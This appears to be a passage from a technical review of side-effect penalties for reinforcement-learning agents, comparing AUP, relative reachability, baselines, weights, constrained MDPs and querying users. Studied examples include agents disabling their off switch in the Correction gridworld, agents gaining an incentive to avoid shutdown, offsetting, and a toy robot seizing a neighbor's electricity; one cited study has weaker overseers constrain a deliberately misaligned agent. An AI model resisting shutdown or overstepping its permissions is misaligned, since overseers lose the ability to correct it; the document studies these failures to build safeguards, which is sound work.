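Here $V_x$ is the value of a state for goal $x$, $w_x$ is the goal's weight, and $f$ turns a change in that value into a penalty. Relative reachability has one goal per state and counts only losses. AUP accepts any reward functions as goals and counts both gains and losses. A designer can mix these choices, for example by using AUP's goals but counting only losses.

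### What the agent's actions are compared with

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but an agent with this baseline is penalized for changes it did not cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock, whose hands move away from their starting positions even if the agent does nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues tested for this in a gridworld sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. With a starting-state baseline, agents trained with either AUP or relative reachability took the sushi off the belt.

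The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the current state with the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in both, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates a different problem when the agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the world where the agent never acted, so an intact vase adds to the penalty at every step. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

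*Conservative Agency* introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent an agent from rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger to reduce its penalty. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing for that step, starting from its current state. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase, so putting it back in danger would only add a second penalty.

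A one-step comparison misses delayed effects, though. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it is about to break, it will break even if the agent now does nothing. Both papers address this with rollouts. They use a model of the environment to simulate further steps of doing nothing after the action and after the no-op, then compare the results.

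Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

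The 2020 paper therefore goes back to comparing with a world in which the agent never acted. To stop the agent from undoing its own task, it suggests rewarding every state in which the task is complete. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to make side effects worthwhile. Some tasks have no final state to reward. An agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid shutdown. The paper concludes that nobody has solved offsetting.

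All these inaction baselines also work badly when doing nothing is harmful. If an agent driving a car does nothing, the car will probably crash, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that, compared with that baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### Why AUP also counts gains

Penalizing only losses does not discourage an agent from hiding to avoid being switched off, so Turner and colleagues use absolute differences. Krakovna and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested an agent that could disable its off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when AUP or relative reachability counted only losses, and left it alone when they counted changes in both directions.

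Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty that counts gains can discourage the agent from making desirable changes, such as improving a workshop for everyone who uses it. Lindner and colleagues argue more broadly that side effects can be good, neutral or bad, and that a penalty needs some notion of value to distinguish them.

### How AUP treats changes that dominance cannot rank

Write $\Delta_i$ for the change in attainable utility for goal $i$, $G$ for the total of all the gains and $L$ for the total of all the losses, counted as a positive number. AUP adds up the absolute changes:

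$$\sum_i |\Delta_i| = G + L$$

A designer could instead penalize the shift in the agent's average power. Since the average rises by gains and falls by losses, the corresponding amount is

$$\Big|\sum_i \Delta_i\Big| = |G - L|.$$

The difference between the two is

$$(G+L) - |G-L| = 2\min(G,L).$$

The two penalties agree exactly when $G$ or $L$ is zero, because then no goal's gain offsets another goal's loss. If $L = 0$, the action is at least as good as the baseline for every goal on the list, and if $G = 0$, the baseline is at least as good as the action for every goal. So the penalties agree when dominance ranks the action against the baseline or when nothing has changed, and they disagree on every incomparable change.

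When the robot converts the metal press, the gains total $G = 4$ and the losses total $L = 3$. The AUP penalty is $G + L = 7$. The average-shift penalty is only $|G - L| = 1$, because the 3 units lost cancel 3 of the 4 units gained. The two penalties therefore differ by $2\min(G, L) = 6$.

Because AUP measures distance from the baseline without ranking outcomes, it can penalize a change that can't be ranked. An action that raises all three attainable utilities by 3 gets the same penalty as one that lowers them all by 3, even though the first outcome dominates the baseline and the second is dominated by it. AUP's penalty is therefore not a measure of power in the sense of Oberman's second layer, where having more options never lowers the number.

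The table gives each workshop action's score, which is the task reward minus the penalty, with $\lambda = 1$ and a scale of 15.

| Action | Gains $G$ | Losses $L$ | AUP | Average shift | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| expand | 9 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **1.00** |
| damage | 0 | 3 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| convert | 4 | 3 | 0.43 | **0.83** | 0.70 |

The robot ruins the saw under AUP, strips the metal press under the average-shift penalty, and takes over the neighbor's electricity under a penalty on losses. The three cases have the same goals, baseline and weight, and differ only in the rule for combining gains and losses.

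In the average-shift penalty, gains and losses can cancel out. If the robot had gained 3 units for wooden parts and lost 3 for metal parts, the penalty would have been zero. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar objection to penalizing losses of empowerment, which is also a single total. If the agent destroys the sushi on the belt and puts a vase in its place, it loses some options and gains others, and the total might not change.

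### A derivation that favors averages

Averaging does have a theoretical argument behind it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model an agent that does not yet know its true reward function but has a probability $p$ of learning it at each step. Until then, the agent should follow the average reward function, $\bar{R}$, while staying able to pursue whichever goal turns out to be right. They prove that it does this if it maximizes

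$$\bar{R}(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\text{average optimal value under the baseline} - \text{average optimal value of } s_i\Big)$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The averages run over the possible true reward functions.

So $\lambda$ can be read as the odds that the correction arrives at the next step. If $p$ is 0.01, $\lambda$ is about 0.01, and if $p$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 1. A designer who expects to correct the agent soon should make it more careful to keep its options open.

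Unlike AUP, the formula gives the agent a bonus for gaining power, because the term in brackets turns negative when average optimal value rises above the baseline. In the workshop, expanding would score higher than it does with no penalty. The model allows this because the agent cannot influence when the human reveals the true reward, and so cannot resist correction. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that in a shared environment an agent may prevent people from correcting it. They also say that choosing the baseline and the treatment of gains and losses "remains more of an art than a science", and that they have not derived AUP or any other existing penalty from their model.

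### The gridworld tests of 2019

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids, each of which has one side effect to avoid:

- **Options.** The agent should not push a crate into a corner on the way to its goal.
- **Damage.** It should not bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction.** It should not disable its off switch.
- **Offset.** It should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back.
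- **Interference.** It should not block a pallet that is moving toward a person.

The agent got a reward of 1 for completing its task. When it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from a separate performance score that the agent never saw. Each trial used 30 random auxiliary goals by default. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed its current best policy for another 2,000. The learning curves show averages over 50 trials.

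One version of AUP relied only on its learned Q-values and compared actions over a single step. The full version also had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead. The researchers changed one design choice at a time in the full version to find out which ones mattered. They also tested relative reachability with discounting and the inaction baseline.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
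|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

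AUP without a model fails Correction because it compares the agent's action with only one step of inaction, so the penalty for escaping shutdown is too small. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and let $\gamma = 0.996$. If the agent disables the switch now, this goal has a value of $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$. In the example that Turner and colleagues use, the value after doing nothing for one step is $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 249$, because an agent pursuing this goal would disable the switch one step later. The penalty is based on this difference of 1, although the difference between staying on and being shut down is close to 250. A comparison over several steps of inaction corrects this, because the simulated agent is shut down during those steps.

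The failures of relative reachability are little evidence against reachability measures in general. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences. Krakovna and colleagues had also found that both measures did well with the stepwise baseline in the sushi, vase and box levels. The two teams' results differ for the starting-state baseline, evidently because of small differences in implementation. In the 2018 paper, all the penalties with that baseline left the off switch alone, while AUP with the same baseline failed Correction in *Conservative Agency*.

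Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli returned to the Options and Damage levels in 2022 with a broader test. They let the AUP agent act for ten steps, switched it to an unseen reward function, and compared its total score with that of an agent trained without a penalty. Over 1,000 random reward functions, the AUP agent did better on 78% in Options but only 49% in Damage, where the median difference was about zero. They could not explain why the results differed between levels.

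They also removed the absolute value, so the penalty became gains minus losses and turned into a bonus when losses were larger. Surprisingly for a penalty that rewards losses, this version produced the same policies as AUP in both levels, so we cannot use these levels to distinguish a measure of distance from a measure of net change. In the workshop, removing the absolute value would raise the score for ruining the saw from 0.50 to 0.90.

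### The SafeLife tests of 2020

Gridworlds of this kind have only dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game that is based on Conway's Game of Life and has billions of states. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have, and a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned reward for creating gray cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The reward did not depend on the green cells, so any damage to green patterns counted as a side effect. The researchers measured these side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have existed without the agent.

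The agent spent its first 100,000 steps exploring at random, and a neural network learned to compress each observation into a single number. This number was the only auxiliary reward, used in place of random rewards for each state, which would have been too hard to learn in such a large world. The agent learned the Q-values for this reward over the next million steps and then trained on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

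| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, easy version | 27.8% | higher than PPO |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Create gray cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower than PPO |
| Create gray cells, with random new yellow cells | 39% | 111% of PPO |

The researchers also tried penalizing every difference from the starting state. In the two middle tasks, this penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. In the last task, where new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

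These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. But the agents faced the same levels in testing as in training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. None of the four tasks included an off switch that the agent could disable.

The tests also provide no evidence about incomparable changes. With a single auxiliary goal, every change is a gain or a loss, so $\min(G,L)$ is always zero and dominance ranks every pair of actions. Performance got worse with four or eight goals, even though more goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, and the researchers did not know why.

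### What came afterwards

The 2020 future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues gives the agent an extra reward for its ability to reach random future goals. To stop it from taking the customer's sushi to keep its options open, the method adds an imaginary second agent that did nothing during the task, and pays out only when both have reached the future goal. If the agent is $n$ steps from the goal and the imaginary one is $n'$ steps away, the value in a deterministic world is

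$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \min\big(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'}\big).$$

The agent is therefore penalized for being further from a goal than the baseline would have left it, but gets no credit for being closer. These are the same incentives as under relative reachability, which also neither penalizes nor rewards gains in power.

In the tests, an exact version of this method avoided all side effects in the levels where the researchers could compute it. A neural network approximation was less reliable. In the largest level, a Sokoban puzzle with three boxes, it averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

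Recent papers still use penalties of this general form. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weight times the rate of harm relative to a reference action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on AUP by adjusting $\lambda$ automatically from observed losses. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about AI systems that care for people, repeats an older concern that the options AUP protects are the agent's own.

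### Choosing the goals and their units

AUP penalizes only changes that affect a goal on the list. If none of the three workshop goals involves the paintings on the wall, the robot can destroy them without penalty. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers a list of all computable utility functions instead. It proves that, with this list, any action that changes how well the agent can do at its own goal also changes how well it can do at some other goal, so every useful action gets some penalty.

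Random goals worked in the gridworlds because attainable utilities often change together. In the Options gridworld, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues argue that if the goals were unrelated, an agent would need an enormous number of them before one happened to penalize the side effect. The result is good evidence that random goals work in small worlds where a crate in a corner blocks the way to many states, but weaker evidence that they would protect something that matters a great deal to people and affects few other goals.

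An agent might also keep its penalty low without limiting its impact. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner responds that designers can also penalize any action that does not bring the agent closer to its own goal than doing nothing would.

The units also matter. If the workshop's designer counts wooden parts in tenths, the baseline for goal 1 is 50 instead of 5, and the scale rises to 60. Ruining the saw now has a penalty of 30/60 and a total score of 0.20, while expanding still scores 0.40. The score for converting drops to about 0.18. The robot now expands, although nothing about the workshop has changed. Listing the same goal ten times would have the same effect.

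Dominance avoids this problem because it depends only on whether each attainable utility went up or down, so the designer can measure each goal in a different unit.

Dividing by a scale solves part of the problem. *Conservative Agency* proves that if the scale is the penalty of a reference action, the scaled penalty stays the same when the designer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by the same positive number or adds the same constant to them. But changing the unit of one goal still changes its weight. And if the scale is total attainable utility, adding a constant also changes the scaled penalty. Adding 5 to each attainable utility in the workshop doubles the scale to 30, which halves the penalties and makes the robot expand.

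Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem in environments that react strongly to small disturbances. If every ordinary movement eventually changes the weather, every action is far from the baseline. A penalty weight high enough to prevent real damage then also stops the agent from acting. Better predictions make this worse because the agent foresees more of these harmless differences.

### Choosing the weight

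The weight $\lambda$ converts impact into task reward, so its meaning depends on the size of the task reward. If the designer doubles the reward, $\lambda$ has to double too for the behavior to stay the same.

In the 2019 gridworlds, AUP without a model never reached its goal when $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every attainable utility to zero. The penalty then equaled the scale, so the net reward for reaching the goal was $1-\lambda$. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. More recently, *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of penalty. When agents trained on that penalty with no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run.

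Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes this approach as slowly raising an impact budget, and notes that impatient people could abuse it by raising the budget too far.

In the workshop, this procedure fails immediately. As $\lambda$ falls, an action first becomes better than waiting when $\lambda$ equals its task reward divided by its scaled penalty. This ratio is 3.5 for damage, about 1.9 for convert and about 1.7 for expand, so the robot first ruins the saw. Damage remains its best option until $\lambda$ reaches 0.75, where all three actions score 0.55. Below that it chooses expand, so at 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, it takes over the neighbor's electricity. Lowering the weight gradually is safe only if some acceptable action offers more reward per unit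 of impact than the harmful ones, and this workshop has no such action.

Krakovna and colleagues chose their weights in two ways. In 2018, they tried values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance score. This was a fair way to compare penalties, but a designer who had such a score could use it as the reward. In 2020, they used the highest weight at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or 90% of it for the neural networks. A designer can apply this rule using only the observed reward, but must assume that the agent can earn that much without side effects. In the workshop, only expanding earns the full reward of 1.0, so a designer following the rule would choose a weight at which the robot expands.

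Some current training methods also weaken the link between a penalty's weight and the agent's behavior. GRPO, a common method, has the agent attempt the same task several times, then standardizes the rewards within that group by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose one of $k$ attempts incurs a penalty so large that the other differences in reward hardly matter. Its standardized score is then about $-\sqrt{k-1}$, which for eight attempts is about −2.6 whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000. *TAP* (2026) tested this by making negative rewards four or eight times larger. Most episodes in its risky settings still ended in a violation, and the agents still rarely checked before acting.

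## Limits on the change for each goal

A designer who doesn't want to choose a penalty weight can limit how far each attainable utility may move. The agent then earns as much task reward as it can while the change for every auxiliary goal $i$ stays within a tolerance $\tau_i$ of the baseline:

$$|\Delta_i| \le \tau_i \quad \text{for every goal } i.$$

With a tolerance of 3 per goal, the workshop robot may expand, which changes each goal by 3, or ruin the saw, which changes goal 1 by 3. It may not convert the metal press, because that raises goal 1 by 4. Expanding has the highest task reward of the permitted actions, so the robot expands. With a tolerance of 2, every action except waiting breaks a limit, so the robot waits. Any other tolerance shared by all three goals also leads the robot to either expand or wait.

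Limits need no exchange rate between goals. If the designer counts wooden parts in tenths, the change for goal 1 and its tolerance both grow tenfold, and the robot behaves as before. Listing the same goal ten times makes no difference either, although it does under AUP. But the tolerances set an exchange rate implicitly, because the rule amounts to

$$\max_i \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\tau_i} \le 1.$$

With tolerances of 3 for wooden parts and 6 for metal parts, a change of 3 for wooden parts counts the same as a change of 6 for metal parts. By varying the tolerances, the designer can make the robot take any of the four actions. For example, tolerances of 4, 3 and 2 make it convert the press, and tolerances of 3, 0 and 0 make it ruin the saw.

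Only the largest scaled change counts, so the number of goals that change doesn't matter. A tolerance of 3 allows expanding, whose changes add up to 9, but blocks converting, whose changes add up to 7. It would also allow an action that raised a thousand attainable utilities by 3 each. This is awkward for a measure meant to catch gains in power, which often show up as moderate gains for many goals at once. The designer could also limit the total change, but adding up changes across goals again requires an exchange rate.

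### Filtering each action

One way to enforce the limits is to remove offending actions from the agent's options at every step, which leaves the set

$$A_\tau(s) = \{a : |Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)| \le \tau_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The agent takes the action in this set that is best for its task. The no-op is always in the set because its change is 0. Krakovna and colleagues note that some methods for safe exploration work similarly, in that the agent refuses any action that would make its starting state too hard to reach.

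The filter checks each step separately, so small changes can add up. With a tolerance of 3, the robot could take over one neighbor's electricity today and another's tomorrow, gaining 3 each time. Like other one-step comparisons, the filter can also score a significant step as a small change. In the earlier off-switch example, disabling the switch counts as a change of only 1, so a tolerance of 1 would permit it.

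An impact budget for the whole episode limits how much small changes can add up to. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) uses such a budget for interventions that consume a resource. The state includes the remaining budget, and the agent may take only actions that fit within it. Doing nothing uses none of the budget, so the agent always has a permitted action. If each goal had a budget of 6, the workshop robot could expand only twice.

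*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also includes the budget in the state but discounts future costs. After a step that costs $c$, a budget of $\delta$ becomes $(\delta - c)/\gamma$. Dividing by $\gamma$ converts the remaining budget into a discounted total that starts from the next step.

Filters can be too strict when the agent has to estimate what is safe. According to *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), methods that keep the agent inside an estimated safe set often get low rewards as well as low safety costs.

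### Capping the expected total

A weaker kind of limit applies to the expected total change over an episode. The standard model for it is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary decision process and sets a limit on the expected total of each. If the cost for goal $i$ is the change in its attainable utility, $c_i(s,a) = |Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|$, the agent's problem is

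$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) applies the same form to language models, training them to maximize a main objective while keeping secondary objectives above adjustable thresholds.

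The limit applies to an average over possible runs, so the agent can exceed it in some runs if it stays below it in others. Suppose the workshop robot acts once, and the designer limits the expected change to 2 for goal 1 and to 3 for each of the other two goals. A filter with the same limits would permit only waiting. Under the limits on expected change, the robot does best by expanding with probability 2/3 and waiting otherwise, which gives an expected change of 2 for every goal and an expected reward of 2/3.

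So a limit that seems to forbid the takeover allows it two times in three. Limiting the expected change makes sense for harms that average out, such as wear on a tool, but not for irreversible harm.

### How multipliers act as penalty weights

The usual way to solve such a problem is to give each limit a price $\lambda_i \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and charge the agent for exceeding the limit:

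$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \sum_i \lambda_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] - d_i\Big).$$

Once the weights $\lambda_i$ are fixed, the limits $d_i$ only add a constant to the objective, so the best policy maximizes the discounted total of $R - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. This is the AUP objective without the scaling and with a separate weight for each goal.

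For any set of prices, the maximum of $\mathcal{L}$ is at least as high as the best task reward within the limits, because a policy that respects the limits incurs no net charge. Each set of prices thus gives an upper bound on that reward, and the best prices are those that give the lowest bound. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the lowest bound equals the best task reward within the limits, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly below every limit. For impact limits, doing nothing is such a policy as long as every limit is above zero.

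Like the earlier argument about feasible sets, the proof relies on the set of achievable time shares being convex. The problem is therefore a linear program in the time shares, even though it is not convex in the policy.

At the optimum, each multiplier equals the extra task reward per unit that the agent could earn if the designer loosened that limit slightly. In the workshop, the multiplier is 1/3 for goal 1 and 0 for goals 2 and 3, because the expected changes for goals 2 and 3 are 2, below their limits of 3. Raising the limit for goal 1 from 2 to 2.1 lets the robot expand with probability 0.7, which raises its expected reward by a third of 0.1. The multipliers are still exchange rates, but they follow from the limits and the environment.

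Nobody has to know the multipliers in advance, because the agent can learn them alongside its policy. After each batch of experience, it updates

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(\text{measured cost}_i - d_i)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price of a goal rises while its cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this process can oscillate, and that the agent breaks the limits when the price reacts too slowly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) likewise notes that the agent may violate its constraints during training while the multiplier is too small. An agent that learns this way in a real workshop could ruin the saw before the price of ruining it has risen.

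A single number per goal also isn't enough if the limit has to hold in every state. To enforce such a limit, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a multiplier that depends on the state, so the penalty can be high in some states and zero in others.

Overman and Bayati use almost the same update to set the weight on an AUP-style penalty, but they limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes, not the change for each goal. Their guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the situations, provided that someone observes the losses and that acting cautiously enough eventually prevents harm. In their software-engineering tests, weaker overseers constrained a deliberately misaligned stronger agent, and the violation rates closely matched the targets. The guarantee covers only how often bad outcomes happen, so the designer has to decide whether a target such as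 5% is acceptable for the worst of them.

### Why one fixed weight does not carry over

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the right multipliers depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know. Like AUP's $\lambda$, the right multipliers also grow with the task reward. A fixed weight of 0.5 on goal 1 would make the workshop robot always wait, but if the task rewards were doubled, the same weight would make it always expand, even though the designer wants the same limit in both cases.

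The highest usable multiplier can vary widely between environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one rule to choose it in five simulated environments. The rule tries fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 and keeps the largest one for which the agent earns more than 75% of its unpenalized return at that value and at every smaller value tried. The result was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

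Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a general case against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They illustrate the tuning that penalties require with a neural network in which at least half of the parameters must be zero. Finding a penalty coefficient that met this requirement closely took seven training runs, while a constrained method can meet it in one. They also argue that limits make it easier to hold people accountable, because raising a limit visibly relaxes the requirement, while someone who lowers a penalty coefficient can call it routine tuning.

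Even the right multipliers may not recover the right policy. In the workshop, a weight of 1/3 on goal 1 leaves the robot indifferent between expanding and waiting, since both have a total of 0. The robot always expands at a slightly lower weight and always waits at a slightly higher one, so no weight makes it expand exactly two times in three.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this also happens in a simple monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. It can do this by choosing at random between the two moves available at each point. But if the designer turns the requirements into fixed bonuses, the agent either stays in one region forever or spends half its time in the middle. The right policy maximizes reward only when all three places are worth the same, in which case every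 other policy does too.

The remedy is to keep updating the multipliers while the trained agent runs, and to let its policy depend on them. Each multiplier then reflects how far behind the agent is on a requirement. In a harder version of the monitoring task, with four regions, all 100 test runs met the requirements. The agent switches between policies that each break some requirement, so that its averages over time meet them all. That works for monitoring, but an agent that ruins a saw cannot make up for it by being careful later.

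A fixed set of weights reproduces the constrained solution when the penalized problem has only one best policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this for objectives with a strictly convex regularizer, an extra term that guarantees a single optimum, commonly a bonus for varied behavior. The proof again requires that some policy meet the limits with a margin.

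Deterministic agents are harder to handle. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, note that deterministic policies matter in safety-critical settings, where a random choice may be catastrophic. But the usual proof does not apply to them, as *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains, because the set of achievable time shares can have dents when the agent may not randomize. (The paper restores the result under an extra assumption.)

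Suppose a robot can do nothing, make a small change with a reward of 0.4 and an impact of 0.5, or make a large change with a reward of 1 and an impact of 1. Doing nothing has no reward and no impact. If the robot's impact is limited to 0.5, it makes the small change. If it instead maximizes reward minus a weight times impact, it prefers the small change to the large one only when the weight is above 1.2, and to doing nothing only when the weight is below 0.8, so no weight makes it choose the small change.

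The equivalence may also fail if the limits must hold for a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) develops a method for this case that does not rely on the equivalence.

### The omelette objection

Krakovna and colleagues object that hard limits are too inflexible to serve as a general rule against side effects. An agent that may never make its starting state unreachable cannot make an omelette, however large the reward, because it would have to break eggs. They agree that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. Otherwise they prefer a penalty, which can stop the agent from walking through a vase to save a few seconds but still let it break eggs for a large reward.

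One reply is to tolerate some loss. How well this works depends on what the tolerance measures. By the earlier calculation for vases, breaking any three vases or eggs that the agent cannot repair reduces average reachability by 0.875. A tolerance large enough for a three-egg omelette therefore also lets the agent break three vases. Separate tolerances for eggs and vases solve this, but the designer then has to know in advance which losses are acceptable. A budget of three broken eggs per episode also requires this knowledge, though it does prevent the agent from breaking the rest of the carton.

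Within its tolerance, an agent also has no reason to be careful. If it may break one vase, it will do so even to finish one second sooner. A penalty discourages this, but a large enough task reward outweighs it, including one that the designer set too high by mistake. In the workshop, a high enough reward for expanding outweighs any fixed penalty, while a tolerance of 2 prevents the expansion whatever the reward. A limit is therefore better for harms that no task reward could justify, and a penalty is better for ordinary changes like a broken egg. A designer can use both at once.

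### Asking which changes are acceptable

The agent can also ask the user what it may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world by features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows it may change some features (free features) and must not change others (locked features). It treats the rest, which are unknown, as locked until the user gives permission. It finds its best policy with a linear program over the time it spends on each state-action pair. The program sets that time to zero for every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

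This is a limit of zero on each such feature, in effect a veto that the user can lift. Asking about every feature would be tedious for the user, so Zhang and colleagues first discard those that no optimal policy would change, whatever the user's answers. In their example, a robot has to switch something off, and the fastest route crosses a carpet. The alternatives go through a door, and some involve moving one of two boxes. The carpet, the door and the two boxes are therefore relevant, while another box and another door are discarded because no answer would make changing them optimal.

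If the robot may ask the user only one question, about $k$ features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret over everything the user might permit. A question's regret is how much worse the robot ends up than if it had asked the best other question about $k$ features, given what the user would actually permit.

Suppose the workshop robot may ask about one item: the neighbor's supply, the saw or the metal press. If it asks about the supply, it could lose at most 0.9, which happens if the owner refuses but would have let it strip the press. If it asks about the saw or the press, it could lose 1.0, because the owner might have agreed to the takeover of the supply. The robot therefore asks about the supply to keep its worst-case loss as small as possible.

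Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6×6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. The robot lost no reward for crossing carpeted cells and a random amount for crossing the others, so it had a reason to ask about the carpets. There was always a path without carpets. In every case where the researchers could compare the two, their algorithm found a question as good as the one from exhaustive search, in much less time. A greedy method often did as well when $k$ was very small but fell behind as $k$ grew. The algorithm's advantage over the other methods was largest when the robot could ask about four features ($k = 4$) and all ten were relevant. When $k$ was close to ten, almost any method worked.

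These experiments assume that the robot already has one safe policy and is looking for a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang and colleagues consider a robot that starts without one. It asks as few questions as it can, on average, to find a safe policy or prove that none exists. Asking is probably the best answer to the omelette objection, because the agent doesn't break eggs by default but the cook can tell it to. But this approach protects only features that someone has listed, and the robot needs a correct model of how its actions change them.

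### Protecting what other people can do

The features in Zhang and colleagues' experiments describe objects, and the attainable utilities in AUP describe the agent. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure what others will be able to achieve after the agent has finished. They give the agent a set $\mathcal{V}$ of possible value functions for these others, with a probability $P(V)$ for each. When the agent reaches a final state $s'$, its reward includes the extra term

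$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\,V(s'),$$

where the "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ sets how much the others count. This is a weighted bonus, so it needs the exchange rate that limits avoid. One variant uses only the lowest $V(s')$. Another replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the initial state, so the agent loses reward for harming others but gains none for helping them.

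The three versions lead to different behavior when an agent has to leave a doll for several others to play with. With the average, the agent puts the doll close to most of them. With the worst case, it puts the doll where the agent furthest away has the shortest possible walk. If it gets no credit for gains, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving the doll would make things worse for one of the others.

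In another test, two agents work at the same time and share the only key to a factory. The table lists their total rewards for different values of the caring coefficient.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| about 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

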